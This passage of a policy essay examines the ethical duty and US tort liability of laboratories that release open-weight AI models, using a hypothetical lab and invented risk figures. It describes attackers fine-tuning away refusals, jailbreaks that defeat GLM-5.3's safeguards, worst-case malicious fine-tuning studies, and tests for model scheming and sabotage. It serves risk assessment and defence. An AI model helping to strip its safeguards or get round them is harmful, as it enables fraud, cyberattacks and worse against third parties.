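So a person cannot justify a wrong by pointing out that someone else was ready to commit it. Larkfield, however, knows of no assassin among its downloaders, and publishing a useful model with care is not wrong. It can fairly consider what other models are available when it works out what withholding its own would achieve, but their existence does not excuse it from running its tests, which cost the same whatever its rivals do.

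Larkfield also needs evidence that the other models are comparable and will be released soon. If two laboratories each publish because they expect the other to, both may be right, but only because neither was willing to wait.

### Why this does not condemn every toolmaker

A kitchen knife manufacturer can be sure that someone will eventually stab a person with one of its knives, even though it doesn't know who. If foreseeing that some harm will occur were enough to create a duty, the manufacturer would be in the same position as Larkfield, and so would nearly everyone who makes anything.

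But foresight is only one of the premises. The knife maker has no easy precaution that would prevent many stabbings and still leave a knife that cuts meat. An attacker who could not get that maker's knife would use another, and a knife does not let one person injure thousands. Fertiliser that can be made into explosives is also a common farm product, but the possible harm is far worse and a seller can easily check an unusual order. Many people accept that the seller should do so, without thinking worse of farming.

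Cost, severity and the available alternatives limit Larkfield's duty in the same way. It owes almost nothing for rude poems and perhaps a warning for scam letters, but for the clinic software it owes the tests, the call to the software's maker and the three weeks. The more severe the possible harm, the more effort it should put into looking for dangers it has not yet found. How accurately a laboratory can foresee these harms is partly an empirical question, but a laboratory that has not tested its model has little excuse for pleading uncertainty.

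Besides precautions before publication, the duty therefore includes honest warnings to downstream developers and help for the people whom misusers are likely to attack.

The argument also doesn't support a general ban on open weights. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls such a ban "a terrible idea", but he wants developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level before release and governments to bar any model that fails its assessment. The epidemic example supports him on the laboratory's own decision. Whether a government should make that decision for the laboratory also depends on how well the government judges risk and how far it can enforce a ban.

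### When neglect becomes fault

Suppose Larkfield never runs the test that would have revealed the flaw in the clinics' software. It can then say it did not know. Lepora and Goodin would ask whether it could and should have known, meaning whether the fact could be discovered and was worth the effort of finding. A few weeks of testing for that ability is clearly worth the effort for a laboratory publishing a model that is good at finding software flaws. Larkfield's ignorance would be a fault, though a smaller one than knowing about the flaw and keeping quiet.

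MacCarthy argues that laboratories should not leave out a safeguard just because people can strip it from open weights. This is right whenever the safeguard takes little effort to add and stops some casual misusers. If it would stop nobody, the laboratory should instead put its effort into precautions that still work after safeguards are stripped, such as the patch.

Repetition makes the fault worse. Suppose the blackmail happens, a dental association writes to Larkfield explaining how, and Larkfield publishes its next model a year later in the same way. Young's forward-looking responsibility involved no blame at first, but Rastogi (2025) argues that people who have it may come to deserve moral scrutiny and even blame. That seems correct here, because Larkfield now knows the kind of harm, the likely victims and the remedy, and has decided that protecting them is not worth three weeks.

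Even so, Larkfield would be to blame for its own neglect, and the next blackmailer would still be the one guilty of blackmail. Larkfield would start to share his guilt only if it shared his purpose, for instance by advertising the model to people who wanted to break into clinics.

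## How negligence, product liability and strict liability apply to a release

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, determines whether Larkfield would also have to pay for its neglect. In the United States most tort law is common law, which judges develop case by case, so it covers new technologies before any legislature acts. Negligence makes a company pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Product liability makes commercial suppliers pay for harm from defective products. Strict liability makes people pay for harm from certain dangerous activities, however careful they were.

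How courts will apply these rules to open weights is largely uncertain. As of 2026, it is not established whether any court has ruled on a releaser's liability for the misuse of downloaded weights. Ramakrishnan's example lawsuits are all against Character Technologies, OpenAI or xAI, and many allege that a chatbot drove its user to suicide or homicide. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the common law called Restatements, which courts often follow. In 2024 it announced a project on AI. The project's two drafters are Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld. According to the institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Geistfeld thought there was too little case law to restate, and he listed the wide use of open-source code among the hard questions.

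### The duty to people one has never met

A negligence claim is easiest to follow when the victim has a physical injury. Suppose the man who broke into the dental clinic also corrupted its records, erasing a warning about a patient's penicillin allergy. The patient, Ruth, spent two weeks in intensive care as a result. The police never find the man, so Ruth sues Larkfield. She has to show that Larkfield owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach was a factual cause of her injury, that the injury falls within the scope of Larkfield's liability, and that the law compensates the kind of damage she suffered.

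Courts start from the broad rule, set out in section 7 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, that people ordinarily owe reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. According to an article in Lawfare, an online legal magazine, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, including when it develops, stores or releases advanced AI. Ruth therefore needs no contract with Larkfield to sue for negligence, and a disclaimer in the model's licence would not stop her, since she never accepted the licence.

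Section 19 of the same Restatement covers conduct that is careless because it foreseeably lets somebody else misbehave. Comment h, an official note to the section, warns against applying this idea too freely. In the passage Ramakrishnan quotes, the comment acknowledges that shops can foresee that some customers will drive cars irresponsibly or misuse guns. But selling either is a normal business, and letting juries decide in every case whether the shop should have screened its customers would be troubling. Judges should first consider whether public policy supports that whole category of claims. They have ruled, for example, that car dealers need not check whether a customer has a valid driving licence.

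In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), however, the Florida Supreme Court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief who might kill someone with it. Ramakrishnan observes that courts often uphold such a duty when a criminal steals something dangerous from the defendant, at least if the harm is highly foreseeable and especially severe.

He cites the anthrax case when discussing a laboratory that fails to protect its weights from theft. Publishing weights differs from losing them to theft because it also benefits many honest people. But if Larkfield must keep a very dangerous model away from criminals, it can hardly be free to publish the same model without considering that they will get it. How closely a release resembles the anthrax case depends on what the model can do. A model that writes fluent letters is more like a car, which nearly everyone uses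 properly. One that can break into hospital networks unaided is closer to anthrax, although hospitals could also use it to find weaknesses in their own networks.

Ruth's claim is also easier to accept because of the precautions it involves. The concern in comment h is that shops would have to vet their customers. Ruth argues only that Larkfield should have tested the model and told the maker of the clinic's software about the flaw. A judge can recognise that duty without requiring anyone to screen downloaders, which would be impossible anyway once the weights were public.

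Even so, her claim might fail at this first step. Ramakrishnan leaves open how far negligence should reach when someone else misuses a model. He thinks judges may need to narrow the duty in many contexts, or dismiss weak claims early, so that fear of litigation does not suppress useful releases.

### Breach and the Hand formula

To prove a breach, Ruth must show that Larkfield took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Other laboratories' practices are relevant but not decisive. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Tugboats commonly lacked one, but the court still found a breach because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Similarly, Larkfield could not excuse itself by proving that other laboratories skip the same test.

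Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal weight, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. Their example is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to an opposing view from Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who contends that AI norms are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law. The tugboat case partly answers Frazier, since the court compared costs instead of waiting for the industry to improve its practices.

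Learned Hand's formula, which weighs the cost of a precaution (B) against the probability (P) and size (L) of the loss, makes the same comparison. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so what counts is the change in probability:

B < (P₀ − P₁) × L,

where P₀ is the probability of the harm without the precaution and P₁ is the probability with it.

Suppose a serious attack on a hospital network would cause $400 million in damage. If Larkfield published its model with no further precautions, the chance of such an attack in the following year would be 5%. Larkfield considers four precautions in order, adopting each one that passes the test before considering the next. All the figures are invented.

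| Precaution | Cost (B) | Chance of an attack, before and after | Expected loss prevented | Careless to omit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test a copy without refusals and report the flaws it finds | $0.5 million | 5% to 3% | $8 million | Yes |
| Give hospital security teams two months of early access | $3 million | 3% to 2% | $4 million | Yes |
| Run another round of refusal training | $2 million | 2% to 1.9% | $0.4 million | No |
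| Keep the weights private permanently | $100 million | 2% to 0.5% | $6 million | No |

The formula would give the wrong answer about refusal training if it used the whole remaining probability of harm instead of the change in probability. When Larkfield considers the training, which costs $2 million, the remaining risk is 2% of $400 million, or $8 million. But the training would prevent only $400,000 of that loss, so Larkfield may reasonably skip it. The order of the rows also affects the figures, because precautions overlap. Early access would probably prevent more if Larkfield had not already tested the model and reported the flaws.

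The $100 million in the last row is the release's value to everyone, and Larkfield would collect only a tenth of it. Courts can count the full amount because they weigh a risk against the social value of the conduct that creates it. On these figures, Larkfield may publish. But if the attack would do more than about $6.7 billion of damage, keeping the weights private would prevent an expected loss greater than the $100 million it would sacrifice, and publishing would be careless.

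A jury would probably never see this table. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. Nobody could know the probabilities this precisely. Jurors who have just heard about Ruth's weeks in intensive care may also give little weight to small benefits for thousands of strangers. The formula is more useful to Larkfield before release, when it can still compare precautions and record the reasons for its choices.

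### Causation, scope and damage

Factual causation may be the hardest part of Ruth's case. She must first prove that the blackmailer used Larkfield's model. Larkfield cannot trace what happens on a private computer, so unless the police find the blackmailer's machine, Ruth may never learn which model he used.

Ruth must also prove that Larkfield's carelessness made a difference, not just that its model did. If the company skipped a test, she has to show that running it would probably have prevented her injury. In the earlier clinic software example, reporting the flaw and waiting for a patch prevented $6 million of an expected $8 million in damage. If Ruth's clinic was typical, the patch would have had a chance of about three in four of protecting it, which meets the usual standard of "more likely than not". But if Ruth argued only that Larkfield should have kept the weights private, the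 company could reply that the blackmailer would have used another model.

Courts sometimes require less proof of causation. In a 1998 case, *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Guido Calabresi, by then a federal judge, ruled that a jury may infer causation when an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely and that kind of accident then happened. This could help Ruth show that the skipped test mattered, but not which model was involved. Courts once allowed people injured by the drug DES to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. But those manufacturers had sold essentially the same drug, whereas one model may be able to exploit a flaw that another cannot find.

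Under the rule on scope of liability, a careless company has to pay only for the kinds of harm that made its conduct careless. Larkfield should have tested whether the model could break into clinics, and Ruth's injury resulted from a break-in, so it falls within the scope. If a downloader had instead used the model to forge a will, skipping that test would not have made Larkfield liable for the forgery.

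The blackmailer's crime does not take the injury outside the scope of liability either. Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965), a criminal act does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of such an act is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. Otherwise a duty to guard anthrax from thieves would be useless, since every theft is a crime. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators fail to take adequate security measures. Hart and Honoré's rule about free choice may protect Larkfield from criminal guilt, but it would not protect the company from negligence liability.

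Ruth can easily prove damage because she was in hospital. The patients the man blackmailed, who were his intended victims, are in a worse position because they lost money and sleep. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law protects people against purely economic or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Fraud and harassment mostly cause such injuries, so current negligence law may give no remedy for much of the misuse that a releaser can expect.

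Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty by borrowing from criminal law and the law on deliberate wrongs. Developers would then have to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be illegal for a person, such as breaking into computers. This might help the blackmailed patients if Larkfield's model carried out the break-in itself, but probably not if it only gave the blackmailer advice.

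He also proposes that an obvious malfunction should be enough evidence of carelessness for a case to reach a jury. This would help the family of someone whom a chatbot urged to commit suicide. It would help less in Ruth's case. A stranger had removed the model's refusals, so the altered copy's behaviour is weak evidence of how carefully Larkfield had worked.

### Product liability and free releases

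Ruth might do better with a product liability claim. In American law, a business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes. A product can be defective because a unit departs from its intended design, because the design itself is unsafe, or because the warnings are inadequate. Courts often judge designs and warnings by standards close to negligence, but the burden of proof can differ. Under California's standard jury instruction on design defects, once the claimant shows that a product's design caused the harm, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

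The law is unsettled on whether an AI model counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one, but this was an early ruling and the parties have since agreed to settle.

Another difficulty is that product liability applies only to commercial distribution, and many releases are free. A free release can still be commercial if the company uses it to promote something it sells. Larkfield sells access to an API, so it would struggle to deny a commercial purpose. But according to Ramakrishnan, the rule would almost certainly not cover a university group that publishes a model purely for research, even if its model was just as dangerous.

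Courts could extend product liability to non-commercial releases. Ramakrishnan warns that because product liability covers everyone in the chain of distribution, a hobbyist who put a defective model into a free app could then become liable along with the laboratory that trained it. Negligence already applies to products that are given away as well as sold, but it would make the hobbyist liable only if he too had been careless.

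Ruth would also have to identify a defect, and a model that breaks into a network when told to is not obviously defective. Her complaint is that Larkfield's procedure was flawed because it skipped a test and published too soon. A jury that has to consider alternative designs may overlook that complaint. She could argue that a safer design would have included refusals nobody could remove, but only if such safeguards were technically possible. When no safer design exists, courts rarely find a product unreasonably dangerous unless it has very little social value.

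Andrew Ng's comparison of models to electric motors has some legal support. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's highest court held that the manufacturer of a non-defective component was not liable, under strict liability or negligence, for harm caused by other companies' products. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against every hazard in every product that might be used with their parts. This reasoning would help Larkfield if a hospital's careless fine-tuning had created the danger. It fits Ruth's case less well, because the model Larkfield published could already find the flaw in the clinic's software.

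### Giving a model away

Under ordinary tort principles, a generous motive does not excuse carelessness, and law professor Bryan Choi sees no reason to treat AI developers differently. Supporters of open releases sometimes assume that nobody can sue over a gift. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) traces this assumption to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over the harm they did.

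*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under the common law, a donor's charitable motive does not affect liability. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection, and they could do the same for people who publish models, for instance by protecting those who had run certain tests. Unless they do, a releaser has no special immunity.

The public benefits of Larkfield's release still affect how much care is reasonable. In the table, they justified publishing the weights but not skipping the tests. Similarly, a soup kitchen that serves tainted stew cannot defend itself by pointing out how many people it fed, but a court can consider those people when deciding whether the kitchen should have closed for a month to replace an old stove.

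### The case for strict liability

Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, believes that the law should treat developing the most advanced AI much as it treats abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks for other people even when done carefully. *Your AI Breaks It?* begins with the examples of dynamite and a neighbour's pet tiger. If the tiger bites off your hand, its owner must compensate you even if he took reasonable precautions.

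Strict liability would help victims because they would not have to prove carelessness. Larkfield knows which tests it ran and what its staff said about the results, while Ruth would need lawyers and experts to find out. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies the need to prove negligence as one of two main gaps in current law. The other is the limited availability of punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's loss that punish the wrongdoer.

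Weil's second argument, as Ramakrishnan reports it, concerns decisions that courts rarely examine in negligence cases. They ask whether a lorry driver drove carefully, but almost never whether he should have taken a shorter route to endanger fewer pedestrians. Similarly, a developer might take every known precaution and still release a model with dangers that nobody yet knows how to remove. If it had to pay for the resulting harm however careful it had been, it would have a reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

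There is also an argument from fairness, which an English judge made in 1880. If a dangerous machine earns enough to pay for the damage it does, its owner should pay, and if it doesn't, the public is better off without it. Ruth gained nothing from Larkfield's release and could not have protected herself against it, so it is hard to justify making her bear the loss, even though the project was useful.

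Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, works out how courts could apply strict liability to some uses of AI. The Restatement (Second) lists six factors that make an activity abnormally dangerous:

- a high degree of risk
- the likelihood that any harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk through reasonable care
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable its location is
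- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Henson applies the factors to a hospital tool that selected patients for extra care and favoured white patients over Black ones. She finds the first three factors arguably count against the tool. She would drop the factors about common usage and location, and add one for harms that developers cannot foresee even when they take reasonable care.

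She also proposes an insurance scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs American nuclear power. Each nuclear operator buys its own insurance, and if an accident exhausts it, all the operators contribute to a second fund, up to a limit. After a sufficiently serious accident, victims have to prove only causation and damage. A similar fund for open-weight laboratories could cover a catastrophe that would bankrupt any one of them. If its rules allowed, it could also pay victims such as Ruth who cannot tell which laboratory's model the attacker used.

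Henson does not argue for strict liability for every harm from AI. Her revised test does not suit deliberate misuse well, because the factor she adds is about surprises, and Larkfield's staff expect people to strip the model's refusals and misuse it. The original third factor fits an open release better, since no amount of care would eliminate misuse.

Courts would face two other obstacles to imposing strict liability. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage cannot count as abnormally dangerous. Weil replies that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. That is true of training, but a releaser would be sued for publishing the weights. Ramakrishnan also expects dangerous abilities to spread as more developers become able to build such models. The second obstacle is that courts have generally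 applied strict liability to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. They reason, for example, that the danger lies in misusing a gun rather than in selling it. A legislature could remove both obstacles, so it still matters whether strict liability would be a good rule.

### Benefits the releaser cannot capture

The main objection to strict liability is that a company may withhold a useful model if it must pay for all the harm but collects few of the benefits, as Larkfield's accounts illustrated earlier. According to Ramakrishnan, supporters of strict liability often fail to address this problem. Weil and the economist Steven Shavell have both proposed making developers pay for the harm and having the government subsidise the benefits separately.

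In principle the subsidy would solve the problem, but Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone could administer it. A general grant would not change Larkfield's reasons for removing a particular ability. Suppose the model's skill at finding software flaws is worth a great deal to hospitals but brings Larkfield nothing, while each attack it makes possible costs Larkfield millions. The company would keep the grant and remove the skill. To prevent this, officials would have to estimate the public value of each ability of a general-purpose model and pay for it separately.

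A narrower rule could apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This is more plausible because few members of the public would miss those abilities. Drawing the line would be difficult for other abilities. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that finds flaws in sophisticated code and another that finds them only in simple code. The important difference is how much harm each is likely to cause, so a court drawing a line between them would have to make much the same judgement as in a negligence case.

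He also argues that negligence law can apply to the decision to release. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground, Lord Reid remarked that people should not play cricket in a place where they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. A jury could therefore find Larkfield careless for publishing a model whose dangers nobody knew how to reduce.

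Strict liability can also give weaker incentives when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. In a hypothetical example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, while an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance. Spending the extra $40 million would reduce the expected damage to the public by $1 billion. But the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so under strict liability the advanced programme would reduce its expected payments by only $25 million, and the developer would choose the basic one.

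Under negligence, the developer could avoid all liability by taking reasonable care. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, adopting it would be worth the extra $40 million, because it would remove the $50 million of expected liability that remains under the basic programme.

This advantage has a limit, even on the same figures. A comprehensive programme costing $200 million would cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1% and would also be worthwhile for the public. But if courts required it, a purely self-interested developer would save money by keeping the basic programme and risking bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan accepts that no form of liability can adequately deter harm on this scale.

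Negligence is the better rule for ordinary misuse because it lets courts count a release's benefits to other people. Under this rule, victims like Ruth bear their own losses when a careful release still leads to an injury. An insurance fund could compensate some of them without making each releaser pay for every misuse of its model.

### Reasons not to investigate

Liability can also discourage a laboratory from testing for dangers. Suppose one of Larkfield's testers writes in a memo that the model can break into clinics' record systems. If Larkfield releases the model anyway, Ruth's lawyers can use the memo to show that it knew of the danger and perhaps to win punitive damages. Without the test, they would have to prove that Larkfield should have discovered the danger.

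Makers of toxic chemicals have faced the same temptation, but Ramakrishnan thinks it is worse in AI. Regulators can make manufacturers in many other industries test their products, whereas AI developers in the United States face much less supervision. The public also depends on these developers to discover the risks, because they employ so many of the leading experts and have the newest models.

The rules on causation may even favour riskier forms of release. A company that offers a model through an API may hold logs that connect the model to an attack, but if it publishes the weights, the victims may never be able to identify the model. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law partly offsets this, because a jury may count the choice of a riskier form against a company that had no good reason for it. Under strict liability the company's reasons would not matter, so it would gain more from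 making the evidence hard to find than it would under negligence.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about keeping records. They cite research on nuclear security, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages its risks can significantly reduce its exposure to liability and make insurance easier to obtain. Both views can be right, because the memo's effect depends on what Larkfield does next. The memo helps to prove that the company took care if it reports the flaw and waits for the patch, but may be the best evidence against it if it files the memo away and publishes on schedule. Testing therefore creates much less legal risk for a laboratory that intends to act on its findings than for one that has already decided to publish.

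Legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harm, or that never hire competent independent evaluators. They could also make directors personally liable if a catastrophe occurs and the company had hired no such evaluators. Ramakrishnan considers these ideas worth exploring but doubts that they would be enough, because they take effect only after someone has been hurt and won a lawsuit. He concludes that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce serious risks beforehand, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they have.

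## Can misuse be foreseen, and how much does a release add?

The hospital example assumed a 5% chance that somebody would use Larkfield's model in a serious attack. No real laboratory has a figure that precise, and the first disagreement between the views about responsibility is whether a laboratory can have an estimate good enough to act on. Someone who would hold only the misuser responsible can argue that nobody can predict what strangers will do with a general tool, or that the strangers would have managed just as well without this one. The middle view is tenable only if both claims are false at least some of the time. Strict liability would apply whether or not they are true, though a laboratory would still want a forecast before deciding whether to publish.

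### Misuse that already happens

Some misuse recurs so reliably that more of it is easy to predict. The clearest case is sexual images of real people made without their consent. People made these long before open-weight models existed. Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open image models made the abuse easier, because one person can fine-tune a model to depict a particular victim and others with no technical skill can then use it. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop. By February 2024 several incidents had clearly harmed people, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that generated images of child sexual abuse might overwhelm police investigators.

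Fraud is also well documented. Criminals use language models to write phishing messages and voice-cloning models to impersonate people. It is less clear how much open weights add, since hosted models also write fluent messages, and email filters can catch a phishing message whether a person or a model wrote it.

Altered models are the most predictable of all, given the thousands of versions that people have already made to disable safeguards.

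Releasers can learn from this record what kinds of harm occur, who the victims tend to be and roughly how the misuse works, which is most of what a duty of care requires anyone to foresee. But the record is poor evidence of how much harm occurs. Releasers cannot see misuse on private machines, so the published record probably under-represents open weights. Incident counts also do not show how many of the incidents would have happened anyway. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found that six did not supply everything needed to show that open models had increased the risk, though they add that this does not make the studies wrong.

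### Misuse inferred from tests

Catastrophes such as engineered epidemics have no comparable record of past cases. Researchers instead test whether a model can perform the tasks needed to cause one, and infer from the results what a misuser might achieve.

Such tests can reveal a danger before it has hurt anyone. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported an experiment with GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Z.ai had released in stages that summer. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, the model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of the browser, at about $1,000 each. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model could build complete attacks by itself. Fasano, Fleischer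 and their colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but an American government laboratory had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

A test usually covers only part of a crime, however. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, points out that anyone using the Firefox attack would still have to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. Tests also don't measure how many people want to commit the crime, or how many would give up halfway.

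Lambert has made the best case for looking at actual damage instead. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at attacking software, and some commentators predicted disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert later argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and that, more than a month after its weights came out, there was little public sign that much had changed. A wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it.

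How much a quiet period proves depends on what people had predicted. If they expected open-weight models to cripple public infrastructure within weeks, a quiet month counts heavily against them. It counts for very little against a rare catastrophe. Suppose the chance that a published model leads to an epidemic is either 2% a year or 0.1% a year, and that we initially consider both figures equally likely. The probability of five years without an epidemic is

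0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 at the higher risk, and 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995 at the lower one.

Five years without an epidemic should therefore raise our confidence in the lower figure only from 50% to about 52%. Settling the question from the record will take a very long time unless an epidemic happens first.

Good test results are not conclusive either. Zhang quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A model may fail a test for a dangerous ability because it lacks the ability or because testers did not know how to bring it out. The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

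### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

Even if Larkfield knew exactly how criminals would use its model, it would still need to know how much harm its release would add. Kapoor and colleagues call this the *marginal risk* of open models, which is the extra risk to society compared with closed models, existing technology or some other reference point. To estimate it, they propose that an analyst identify the threat and the likely misusers, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, assess how easily defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties.

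The baseline used for comparison can completely change the estimate of how much a release adds. Suppose Larkfield builds 100 practice copies of small clinics' networks and asks people with modest computer skills to break in, giving them different tools each time. With a copy of Larkfield's model that doesn't refuse requests, they get into 36 of the networks (all figures are invented).

| What the intruders could use instead | Networks entered | What Larkfield's model adds |
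|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking tools, with no AI | 4 | 32 |
| The best closed model, with its safeguards working | 10 | 26 |
| The best existing open model, with refusals removed | 31 | 5 |
| The best closed model, if intruders could bypass its safeguards | 58 | Nothing (22 fewer) |

Depending on the baseline, an opponent of the release could accurately say that Larkfield's model makes break-ins nine times as successful, or a supporter could say that it is well behind the best models. The most useful baseline for Larkfield's own decision is the best existing open model, because a criminal who could not get Larkfield's weights would probably download that one. Against that baseline, the release adds five successful break-ins per hundred attempts. The total could still be large, since 2,000 attempts a year would mean 100 more clinics broken into.

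The two closed-model rows differ so much because safeguards can keep a criminal from using all of a model's ability. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. A releaser that compares its model with a closed one should therefore say whether the comparison includes the closed model's safeguards.

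Marginal risk also varies by type of misuse and over time. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged it considerable for sexual images, where open models let unskilled people do something new and defences were weak. They judged it low for finding software flaws automatically, partly because they knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model this way. They said this second judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The results for GLM-5.3 make that judgement out of date, though not the method behind it.

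### Testing the worst case

A laboratory that tests only the model it plans to publish can badly underestimate the risk. OpenAI's release version of gpt-oss scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained a copy to comply and to do better at biology, the copy scored above their estimate for human experts.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues ran this experiment before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialised training data and had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but could not train such a model from scratch. They then modified the larger gpt-oss model as this attacker might.

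They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusals almost to zero without harming its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions. They compared it mainly with OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

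In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, but not by much. On tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek's model. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. The altered model stayed below o3 on every test, and no model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the altered model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. That many failures would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network.

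OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of danger, which in biology means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological risk but did not substantially advance what people could already do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The study was an advance on counting refusals, but its comparisons could overstate or understate the danger of gpt-oss. The researchers did not give the rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. But their training data were narrow and their tools simple, so a patient attacker might get more out of the model than they did. Most of the tests also used harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

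Results like these also go out of date. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models struggled to carry out complex cyber operations from start to finish. A little over a year later, anyone could download a model that built complete attacks. Another laboratory could not rely on the 2025 findings by then, though this does not make the decision to publish gpt-oss wrong.

Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its internal tests covered weapons and cyberattacks, ordinary harmful requests, and harmful text, image or audio prompts in 17 languages. Four outside organisations also had early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users. FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage by the model.

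The company then fine-tuned variants of both models to comply with harmful requests and tested them on weapons and cyber tasks. The variants gave no new help and performed about as well as existing open models. Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling might make existing abilities easier to use, for instance because it handles images and sound and is easy to customise. It concluded that publishing was unlikely to add material risk.

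The Inkling assessment covered more kinds of harm than the gpt-oss study and involved more outsiders, but it is harder to check. Thinking Machines described its conclusions without giving scores, so a reader cannot tell whether "comparable" means one point apart or ten. The company says it trained the variants to comply, but does not mention the kind of specialist training OpenAI used to strengthen dangerous abilities. The conclusion also depends on the open models other companies had already published. Without them, the same results might have justified keeping Inkling private.

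### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models tend to reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones. This lag helps a releaser to predict misuse, because it can study what people are already doing with closed models of similar ability. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Epoch AI and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka all estimated the lag in the second half of 2026. Their figures appear in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in the work of Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and in that of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

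| Estimate | What it measures | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July | Long attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | An index of general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |

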